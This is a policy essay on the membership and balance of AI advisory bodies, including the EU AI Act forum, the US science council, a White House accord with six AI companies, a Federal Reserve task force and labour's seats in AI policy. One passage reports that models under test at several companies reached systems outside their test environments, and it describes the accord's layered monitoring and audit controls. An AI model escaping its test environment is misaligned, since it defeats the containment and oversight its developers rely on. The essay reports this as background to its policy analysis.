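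The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* reports 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity and the three European standards organisations also have permanent places. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by ECNL, a civil society organisation with its own member on the forum, counts 36 members from registered non-profits, about a fifth of the total. ECNL considers this too few seats for groups that defend rights and the public interest. The count does not settle whether the Commission broke Article 67, because universities can also be non-commercial and a trade association may register as a non-profit while speaking for companies.

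The forum's influence also depends on when officials consult it. It gives opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which brings together the member states, but the Commission must consult it when preparing requests for technical standards. The forum was set up nine months after applications closed. ECNL notes that the Commission was meanwhile working on guidelines for high-risk systems and on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. In April 2026, 35 organisations and researchers asked the Commission's AI Office for a clear timeline for setting up the forum. *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns that the lack of a timeline could exclude the communities most affected by AI risks.

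The scientific panel has 60 members and focuses on general-purpose AI models. It can formally alert the Commission's AI Office to systemic risks. Each EU country and each associated European country must have between one and three experts on the panel, and at least 80% of members must come from these countries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Members serve in a personal capacity. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and that their declarations of interest are public. As worded, the employment restriction means a former employee of an AI company could join. The University of Cambridge names three of its researchers among the members, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

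The Commission made these appointments under the original text of the AI Act, because the Digital Omnibus took effect only in July 2026. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) summarises EU law as of mid-August and mentions a new timetable for several high-risk duties, but no change to the forum or the panel.

A group that thinks the forum is unbalanced has few ways to force a change. To sue in the EU's courts, it would generally have to show that the Commission's decision concerned it directly and individually, which is difficult for an organisation that never applied. It could also complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration and whose earlier inquiry into expert groups helped bring about the 2016 rules. The Ombudsman can recommend a different membership but cannot order one.

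## Who has been appointed and invited

Laws on advisory bodies generally require balance without setting quotas, so assessing a body's balance requires classifying each member. The result can depend heavily on the method used. A professor who has founded a start-up could be classified as academic or industry, and a retired chief executive as industry or independent.

A simple rule is to put each person in one category, according to their main employer when the government chose them. Industry covers companies, investors and trade associations, while academia covers universities, research institutes and think tanks. Labour means trade unions, and civil society means cause groups and other non-profits that do not represent an industry. Serving politicians and officials have their own category. Retired company heads count as industry unless they have a new main job elsewhere. Financial ties,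 such as shares or a start-up on the side, do not change a person's category, but a careful researcher notes them where they are publicly known.

The rule sorts people by where they work, which is only a rough guide to what they think. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, sat on an EU expert group on AI in 2018 through his investment company, so he counts as industry. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much tighter control of advanced AI.

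### The President's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is a panel of volunteers from outside the federal government who advise the White House on science and technology policy. President Trump named its first 13 members on 25 March 2026. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* gives only their names, but *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) adds their positions, so the rule can be applied.

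Seven of the 13 members run, have run or founded large computing companies. They are Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google's parent company Alphabet, Safra Catz and Larry Ellison of Oracle, Michael Dell of Dell Technologies, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Lisa Su of its rival AMD. Marc Andreessen is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy companies. David Friedberg used to run an agricultural technology company, and Fred Ehrsam co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and now runs a neurotechnology start-up. The only academic is John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The other 12 members (92%) come from industry, and none come from labour or civil society.

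Financial ties make the list look even more uniform. Martinis co-founded a quantum computing company, Qolab, so all 13 members have led, founded or invested in a company. Some of the 12 also have business ties to each other. Two come from Oracle, Andreessen has long sat on Meta's board, and Google and Nvidia have both invested in Mumgaard's fusion company. But their interests differ. Nvidia and AMD compete for the same customers, and Meta, which buys huge numbers of chips, would like them to be cheaper. The council could have a real argument about an issue such as export controls on chips, but is much less likely to have one about an issue that divides employers from employees.

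The White House said in March that it would soon appoint more members, up to a total of 24. Even if it gave every remaining seat to someone from outside industry, the 12 company leaders and investors would still hold half.

Taylor reports that 15 people served on the council in Trump's first term. Eight were university scientists and seven came from industry, of whom two were chief executives and five were chief technology officers or heads of research. Taylor finds a similar pattern under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. Industry's share has roughly doubled since Trump's first term, from 47% to 92%, and the companies' bosses have mostly replaced their technical staff. Only Su and Dell had served before, Su under Biden and Dell under Bush.

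The change in seniority may matter as much as the change in numbers, because a head of research usually knows more than a chief executive about how a system fails. Among the new members, Huang and Su did train as electrical engineers, and DeWitte and Mumgaard have doctorates in their fields. But a chief executive has a stronger duty to shareholders than a laboratory head does, and less time to read drafts.

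The council's range of expertise has also narrowed. When the Biden White House announced its council in 2021, it said the members' expertise ranged from astrophysics and agriculture to immunology and social science. Taylor considers the new membership more narrowly focused on developing technology.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the council, wrote that it would make recommendations to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI and other technologies. His co-chair, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said it would focus on the opportunities and challenges that new technologies present to American workers, and on keeping the United States in the lead.

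The appointments make sense if the aim is to win. The people on the list decide where to build data centres, which chips to design and how to power them, so a plan they thought unworkable would probably fail. The appointments are harder to justify if the aim is to help workers. Chief executives know what they plan to automate, which is useful, but nobody on the list has the job of saying what that automation will be like for the people who now do the work.

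### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six months after those appointments, the administration made its main agreement with the AI industry without an advisory body. On 29 September 2026, Trump met technology executives at the White House, and they signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which belongs to his company SpaceX, and the White House now lists SpaceX as the signatory.

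The meeting followed a run of accidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies agreed to establish:

1. Internal controls, with which the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also ensure that its models do not break into other systems.
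2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. None of the commitments is legally binding. Trump told reporters the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

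No union, consumer group or university signed the accord, and the four layers give such groups no role unless a company hires one as its evaluator. Companies that did not sign, including small developers, have no say in the standards that the six signatories develop together, although customers and officials may come to expect all companies to meet those standards.

### The task force and the risk report

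On 4 October, Trump announced a government task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also names Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

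All six are federal officials, so the balance requirement does not apply to the task force. Under the counting rule they all belong in the government category, though at least one, Kupor, has a notable tie to industry, having spent more than a decade at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the administration. Trump said that the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. He did not mention unions or professional associations. The groups he named can expect at most to be consulted, and the officials will decide how much.

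The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that this started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. The group must analyse and report on AI's risks and opportunities by then, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord, while Michael builds a system through which companies will warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar incidents. The task force's leaders also warned the companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports or poor attempts to fix the problems. The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

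At the same meeting, the task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science council. The report will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

Two members of the science council, Huang and Zuckerberg, signed the accord for their companies, and a third, Brin, co-founded Google, which also signed. Three of the six signatories therefore have a founder or chief executive on the council. The council will advise the government on how to control the signatories' models, which is more or less the subject of the accord. Its one academic, Martinis, is a quantum physicist and not a specialist in AI safety.

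The arrangement makes information capture easier, because the officials who receive the report will have few independent people on the council to ask about it. The report could still be accurate and critical. Huang and Zuckerberg can find out things about their companies' controls that no outsider could, science councils often call in other experts for their reports, and some of the other members might want to point out a rival's weaknesses.

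On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies and set dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company has committed to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each has also committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies' standards are due 12 days before the task force's time runs out, so the companies will settle them before reading the science council's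 report unless the council works quickly.

### The argument over the accord

Tom Wheeler made the main objection in October, arguing that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His article, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), was published by the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Obama and had earlier led the trade associations of the cable and wireless industries.

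The December dates give a company a deadline for hiring an auditor, but the company still chooses the auditor and can decide what the auditor may look at. A comparison with financial auditing makes Wheeler's point clearer, since the four layers closely resemble the way a listed company checks its accounts. Listed companies also choose and pay their own auditors, but after the Enron scandal Congress created a board that sets standards for those auditors and inspects their work, and companies must publish the auditor's opinion. No equivalent body inspects the auditors of the accord's signatories. Clayton should know the difference, because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees that board.

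The administration's case rests partly on a general preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration for this approach. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Sacks's view that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg stressed that the industry needs the public to be confident that the technology works as intended, which would give companies a reason of their own to keep the promise.

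Supporters can also point out that the six companies agreed to outside audits within weeks of the summer's incidents, while Congress would almost certainly have taken longer. A hurried law might also have required a kind of test that was out of date within a year. And a public promise has some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman sits on the task force, can act against companies that deceive their customers.

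These are good reasons to start with a voluntary agreement, but not to limit it to companies. The White House could have asked independent researchers to draft the minimum standards, or consumer groups to comment on them, and still avoided legislation. Even the signatories disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start".

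### Other AI bodies and summits

The science council has unusually few members from outside industry, but people from companies also held the largest share of seats on several earlier bodies. The table applies the same rule to the people or organisations that the hosts announced. It describes the split in words where only a rough estimate is reliable, and uses "about" where a few members could fit more than one category.

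| Body or event | Counted | Industry | Academic | Labour | Civil society | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US science council, March 2026 | 13 people | 92% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| EU expert group on AI, 2018 | 52 people | about 46% | about 34% | 2% | about 12% | about 6% |
| First US Senate AI forum, September 2023 | 22 people | about 60% | about 5% | 14% | about 20% | 0% |
| US Homeland Security AI board, April 2024 | 22 people | 59% | 9% | 0% | 18% | 14% |
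| UN scientific panel on AI, 2026 | 40 people | small minority | large majority | little or none | small minority | little or none |
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | about 85 organisations | about 47% | about 53%, with civil society | 0% | counted with academic | left out |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | over 1,000 people | no reliable split | no reliable split | no reliable split | no reliable split | no reliable split |
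| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | many thousands of people | no reliable split | no reliable split | no reliable split | no reliable split | no reliable split |

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, set up in 2018 to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations on AI, came closest to an even split between industry and everyone else. Its civil-society members included two European consumer organisations and the digital rights group Access Now, and the European Trade Union Confederation held the one labour seat. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained afterwards that the group had only four ethicists, though its first task was to write about ethics. About a third of the group were academics, but that category is broad, and many of them were computer scientists or engineers.

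Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed-door forums on AI in the autumn of 2023 and invited more than 150 people. The figures in the table cover only the opening session, which drew most of the attention because Musk, Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sam Altman of OpenAI attended. Three of its 22 guests were union leaders, the highest labour share in the table. This session is a poor guide to the series because the senators chose different guests for each subject and devoted one later session to the workforce.

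The Department of Homeland Security's board had the narrower job of advising on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power, transport and communications. That explains why the chief executives of Delta Air Lines and the oil company Occidental sat beside those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not why nobody represented the people who operate the infrastructure. The rule also makes the board look less tied to industry than it was. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, counts as one of its two academics, but she had been chief scientist at Google's cloud business and was founding an AI start-up that year. The Trump administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

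The UN panel is the clear exception to industry's lead. The General Assembly created it to assess the science of AI and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. That limit would have allowed Oracle's two seats on the American science council, but it prevents a few large companies or universities from filling a panel. Most of the UN panel's members are academics because of its purpose, since a government or international body that wants a summary of research will mostly look for researchers. Labour is no better represented on the panel than it was on the American board.

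### What the summits' guest lists leave out

The British government published a list of the organisations it had invited to the summit at Bletchley Park. Companies and their associations made up a little under half of the organisations outside government. The rest, which the list groups together as academia and civil society, were less of a counterweight to industry than that grouping suggests, because they ranged from university departments to charities that fund AI safety research. The list included no trade unions. Shortly before the summit, Britain's Trades Union Congress and other groups organised an open letter in which more than 100 signatories complained that the event had pushed aside the workers and communities most affected by AI. The government had chosen to concentrate on extreme risks from the most advanced models, which largely determined who seemed relevant.

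The later hosts admitted many more people. France brought more than 1,000 people to Paris from over 100 countries, and India combined its summit with a large public exhibition. Any group's share of attendance at either event would depend on whether one counted speakers, delegates or all visitors, and it would mean little because some attendees had much better access to leaders than others. President Macron gave a dinner at the Élysée Palace for heads of government and technology executives, and the programme in New Delhi included a round table for chief executives. A chief executive at a table with the prime minister could change his mind much more easily than a charity worker with a badge for the exhibition hall.

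### Equal admission and unequal access in the EU code of practice

The same problem is better documented in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. The code covers transparency, copyright and safety. Companies that provide these models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, so it mattered a great deal who shaped the text.

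In the summer of 2024, the Commission's AI Office invited anyone with a relevant interest to apply, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September. They included model providers, companies that build products on the models, authors' and publishers' organisations, universities and a large number of civil-society groups. The participants divided into four working groups. The independent experts who chaired the groups, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former Dutch member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, wrote the text. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and every participant could send written comments after each one.

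Besides the meetings that everyone could attend, the AI Office invited the providers to separate workshops with the chairs to discuss each draft. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave large technology companies a structural advantage. Other participants mostly met the chairs in large online sessions, where few people got to speak and many could do little more than type a question and vote for other people's.

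The difference in speaking time alone would be large. If everyone spoke at a two-hour meeting of a 250-person working group, each person would have less than half a minute. In a workshop of the same length with 20 companies, each company would have six minutes, enough to explain why a test will not work, hear the chair's objection and suggest different wording. Written comments do not make up for this, because the people who submit them cannot tell which points puzzled the chairs or what the companies said against them.

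The Commission answered that the providers were in a different position from everyone else because they would have to sign the code and follow it. The AI Act partly supports this view, since it allows the AI Office to invite providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up codes, and describes civil society, academia and other industry as supporting the process. The Commission also said it would share the workshop minutes with all participants so that the talks would not be secret.

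The argument that people who must carry out a policy should help design it justifies some separate meetings with the companies. The chairs had to know which measures the companies could put into practice, and that is hard to learn in a meeting of hundreds of people. The argument gives weaker support for separate talks on what the code should protect people from, since the companies have no special authority on that. The minutes made the meetings less secret, but they came afterwards, when nobody else could reply to what a company had told the chairs.

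Critics saw the effect of unequal access in the third draft. The chairs had moved several risks, including large-scale discrimination, from the list that providers had to assess to one that they could merely consider. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process that month because it thought the draft did nothing to protect access to reliable news. The chairs had a legal reason for the shorter list, since the AI Act's safety duties for the largest models cover only "systemic" risks, those specific to the most capable systems. The order of events fits either explanation, so telling them apart would require comparing what the companies asked for in the workshops with what changed in the next draft, and checking whether other participants had asked for the same thing.

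The extra access did not get the companies everything they wanted. After the chairs published the final code on 10 July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went further than the AI Act.

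## Workers, teachers and health workers in AI policy

Labour held few or no seats on most of the recent AI bodies, and in 2026 it got none on a US Federal Reserve task force studying what AI and other new technologies will do to productivity and employment. The task force is one of five that Kevin Warsh, the Fed's new chairman, announced in June to review how the central bank makes policy. Congress has told the bank to pursue maximum employment as well as stable prices, so a mistake about AI could be harmful. If officials underestimate job losses, for example, they may keep interest rates high while unemployment rises.

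The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists the task force's three leaders, whom Warsh named on 9 July: Marc Andreessen, Asha Sharma and Charles Jones. Andreessen is a venture capitalist who also sits on Trump's science council. In *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations*, Rugaber (2026) describes him as a major investor in AI and cryptocurrency firms. Sharma is an executive vice president of Microsoft and runs its Xbox games business. Jones is a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic.

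Senators objected within a week. At a hearing on 15 July, Tina Smith asked Warsh who would bring the perspective of working people, and suggested a labour leader or a labour economist. According to FedScoop's *Fed won’t outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* (2026), Warsh replied that Jones had studied how technology shocks help and hurt workers, and that the task force would hear from people affected by AI. "We haven't outsourced this decision to three people," he told Smith, explaining that the task force only advises and that he and 18 colleagues will decide what to do with its recommendations.

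Six Democratic senators wrote to Federal Reserve Chair Warsh on 12 August. *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (Senator Warnock's office, 2026) points out that all three task force members have direct financial ties to the AI industry. It asks Warsh to add worker representatives without such ties before the task force makes any recommendations. Warsh had said in July that he wanted each task force to have a "family fight" between experts who disagree, and the senators replied that three people with financial ties to the same industry were unlikely to have one. The senators had no balance requirement to cite, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act exempts the Federal Reserve. *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed's AI task force* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve confirmed receiving the letter and said it planned to respond.

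Warsh is right that the task force has no power to set interest rates. But advisers can still influence a decision by choosing which questions the staff work on and shaping which forecasts look reasonable. The senators were asking about the advice, which is the part Warsh said he had handed over.

The task force held a public conference in San Francisco on 16 November. In its *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026), the San Francisco Fed promised input from "a wide range of stakeholders". Of the 13 speakers from outside the central bank, seven came from companies or investment firms, four came from universities or research institutions, one ran a hospital chain and one, Gina Raimondo, was a former commerce secretary. None came from a union or another workers' organisation. Smith got part of what she had asked for, because one of the academics, Cecilia Rouse, is a labour economist.

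Workers' concerns did come up. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that Warsh spent more time on the downsides of AI than in earlier speeches and mentioned the risk of widespread job loss. Jones, the member who knows most about labour markets, sat in the audience and did not speak. Brown (2026) reports in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* that Andreessen explained that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Jones's tie to the industry therefore deprived the task force of his expertise at its own event, whether or not the tie would have affected his judgement.

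Andreessen told the conference that AI may change the economy less than people hope or fear, because regulation and weak competition slow down sectors such as health care and education. He said these sectors "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". No teacher or nurse was on the programme to discuss whether these rules protect anyone. The task forces' recommendations are due by the end of the year, though Warsh has warned that some may be late.

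### What front-line staff can see

The hospital executive at the conference, Erik Wexler of Providence, said that AI tools which transcribe appointments save some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 238 physicians in Los Angeles, found much smaller savings. Each physician was given one of two such tools or neither. One tool cut the time spent on each note by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits. Wexler may well be right, since he was talking about only some physicians and the tools have improved since the trial. But a policymaker who heard only from him would learn about the best cases and not about why other doctors left the tools switched off.

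Clinical alerts show the problem more starkly. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals had installed software from the records company Epic to warn staff of it early. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the warnings against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The software missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Only 7% of sepsis cases involved a patient whom the software flagged and staff had not already treated promptly. Epic's own figures had suggested much better accuracy, and the company later revised the model.

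A nurse who had answered those alerts for a month would probably have noticed that most were false. She would have found it much harder to notice the patients the alerts missed, and identifying them took a researcher with thousands of records. Front-line staff and outside evaluators see different failures, so a health panel needs both.

Staff also know what they do to make a system work. Duke University Hospital built its own sepsis tool and had specialist nurses watch its warnings and phone the emergency doctors. Elish and Watkins (2020) found in *Repairing Innovation* that the nurses had worked out how to check a patient's record before calling, when to call a busy doctor, and how to phrase the warning so that the doctor would not feel second-guessed. None of this was in the software, so a hospital that bought the same tool without such nurses might get much worse results and blame the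 algorithm.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) describes how nurses in 11 Thai clinics used a Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs. The system had performed very well on good images, but in the clinics it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade, largely because few clinics had a room they could darken. Nurses then had to tell patients to travel to a specialist, sometimes when the nurse thought she could read the photograph herself. The nurses could have told the developers about the lighting before the system was used on patients.

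The useful knowledge teachers bring is mostly about how pupils use a tool when left alone with it. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary pupils either an ordinary chatbot for maths practice, a tutoring version, or neither. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it, apparently because many had been asking it for answers. The tutoring version largely removed the harm, but a company looking only at usage and practice scores would have considered both versions successful. The tutoring version's instructions included a rule against giving the answer away, along with hints and common mistakes that teachers had written for each problem.

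Some failures in schools have less to do with learning than with safety and privacy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* describes a security camera system in Baltimore County that mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and a start-up under contract to Los Angeles schools that misused pupils' data. Teachers could have helped with the first by explaining how a school reacts to an alarm, but detecting the second would have taken an auditor, since it is hard to see how a classroom teacher could have noticed the misuse.

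In other jobs, workers know most about how AI changes their tasks, which often differs from what the employer bought it for. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official pay records. Chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4% of workers, including some who did not use chatbots. Humlum gives the example of teachers, who now spend time checking whether pupils wrote their own homework. A head teacher would not find that work by counting software licences. The pay records, however, showed almost no effect on earnings or hours, which individual workers could not have established by comparing their experiences.

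Workers can also be wrong about their own experience. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but the trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps or hinders their work. The same caution applies to a 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses by the union National Nurses United. About two-thirds of those whose hospitals used software to rate how ill patients were said that its ratings did not match their own. The union opposes much of this software, and the survey results don't establish whether the nurses or the software were right, but they do show where hospitals ought to check.

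### What happens when workers get a say

A group can bring good information to a meeting without changing the outcome. Economists have tested this best in companies, because several European countries require large firms to give employees seats on the board.

After a rule change in Germany, smaller stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 still had to let workers elect a third of the supervisory board, but those founded later did not. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared the two groups in *Labor in the Boardroom*. Having workers on the board did not raise wages or labour's share of the firm's income. Firms with worker directors owned more buildings and machinery and outsourced less, although critics of the system had predicted that it would deter investment.

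Studies of other Nordic and German-style systems mostly agree. Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation from 1991. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) found that this had little or no effect on pay or on how many people left their jobs, and perhaps slightly improved how workers rated job quality. Norwegian workers earn more in firms where employees sit on the board, but *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol and colleagues, 2020) found that this was because such firms are larger and more unionised.

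These null results have at least two possible explanations. Workers usually hold a minority of board seats, so shareholders can outvote them. And in countries where unions already bargain over pay for whole industries, a few board seats may add little. If the second explanation is right, seats might matter more in the United States, where workers have fewer other ways to influence their employers, but nobody has tested that.

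Research specifically on technology is a little more encouraging. In a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, Belloc, Burdin and Landini's *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023) found that those with elected employee representatives were more likely to use robots, data analytics and similar tools. The study cannot show that representation caused this, but it is evidence against the fear that representatives mostly block new technology. Adam Litwin's *Technological Change at Work* (2011) examined the introduction of electronic records in clinics of Kaiser Permanente, a large unionised American health system. The records improved performance more where staff were more involved in how their clinic ran.

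That fits the hospital studies. Involving staff seems to help most with making a particular system work in a particular place, while board seats seem to do little for pay. A place on a government task force is further from the workplace than either, and it usually gives workers only a chance to be heard. One union member on a national AI council is unlikely to change anyone's wages, but she might stop the council from recommending something that staff could not carry out on a ward or in a classroom.

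### Places in law and in practice

When a law leaves the choice of members open, labour in the United States has tended to get one seat or none. The National AI Advisory Committee started in 2022 with 27 members, one of whom, Amanda Ballantyne, ran the AFL-CIO union federation's technology institute. In April 2025 President Trump created a White House task force on AI education by executive order. The order provided for teacher training, but all the task force's members are federal officials, so teachers have no seat. Companies soon took part in the task force's work when the White House invited them to pledge technology and training for schools.

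Health workers are somewhat better represented if doctors are included. The Food and Drug Administration's advisory committee on digital health, which discussed generative AI in medical devices in 2024, has nine voting seats for experts, many of them physicians, and a non-voting industry representative. No seat is reserved for a nurse, although nurses answer most bedside alerts. By contrast, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires the federal committee on health information technology to include an unspecified number of "ancillary health care workers", as well as doctors, patients and software developers.

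State legislatures have been more specific. A 2023 Illinois law created a generative AI task force with two seats for teachers recommended by a statewide teachers' association, two for statewide labour associations and two for business associations, but it reserved none for nurses. In the same year, Texas created a seven-member AI council of legislators, an official and experts in subjects such as ethics and law enforcement. It reserved no seats for labour or industry, so a missing union seat does not always mean that industry is represented and labour is not.

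Nurses hold far more seats on committees within hospitals than on state bodies. Since 2021, New York has required hospitals to run committees on staffing levels, and at least half of the members must be nurses and other front-line staff. These committees could easily take up software that predicts how many nurses a shift needs. Legislators seem more willing to reserve seats for nurses in hospitals than at the state level, perhaps because they can see exactly which hospital decisions will affect them.

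Several countries outside the United States give workers a formal part in AI policy through means other than advisory seats. Spain's government negotiated its 2021 law on delivery riders with the two main union federations and the employers' associations. The law requires all companies, not only delivery firms, to tell workers' representatives how their algorithms affect working conditions. In Germany, employees elect works councils, which have a say in how employers introduce software that monitors staff. Since a 2021 reform, a council that has to assess an AI system can call in an outside expert at the employer's expense. This addresses a weakness of many labour seats, whose holders may have no technical staff. Germany's national AI policymaking is more like that of the United States. Only one of the 19 outside experts on its parliament's 2018–2020 AI inquiry sat as a union official, Lothar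 Schröder of the service union ver.di.

The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, goes furthest in giving workers a formal role in policymaking. Each country sends four voting delegates to its annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. In 2025 the delegates agreed to draft a binding treaty on platform work that would also cover the automated systems that assign jobs and suspend accounts.

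### The teachers' academy and the Microsoft agreement

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has 1.8 million members, mostly in education but also including nurses. It negotiates directly with AI companies instead of waiting for governments to include it in policymaking, and it also accepts funding from these companies. In July 2025 it set up the National Academy for AI Instruction in New York City to train teachers. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, reports that the academy came out of a five-year, $23 million partnership with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the partners' figures at the time, Microsoft was giving $12.5 million and OpenAI $10 million, partly in technical help, while Anthropic gave $500,000 for the first year.

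On 9 September 2026 the National Academy for AI Instruction and Microsoft announced a contract on pupils' data. Under the academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a company may not use what pupils or teachers type to train AI models, except for narrow safety purposes. It may not sell the data or use it for advertising. Its products may not make decisions for teachers or pupils without meaningful human review. Gioino (2026) adds in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* that the company must report breaches within 72 hours and submit to audits, and that districts which sign on can cancel their contracts and seek damages if it breaks the rules.

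The two sides describe the deal differently. AFT president Randi Weingarten calls it "hard-fought" and "iron-clad" in the union's press release. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* says the commitments reflect principles the company "has long championed". These descriptions could both be true. A company can give up very little by signing a promise it already keeps, while schools gain a good deal because Microsoft could change a policy, but not a contract, whenever it liked.

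How much schools gain depends on the agreement's terms. The protections apply to districts that opt in, although Gioino quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that they would cover every district from 1 November whether or not it opted in. K-12 Dive reports that districts can opt in without renegotiating their contracts. The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it. It covers only products designed and marketed mainly for education, and excludes general-purpose office, search and communication tools even when schools license them. A pupil who writes an essay with a general-purpose assistant may therefore have none of these protections.

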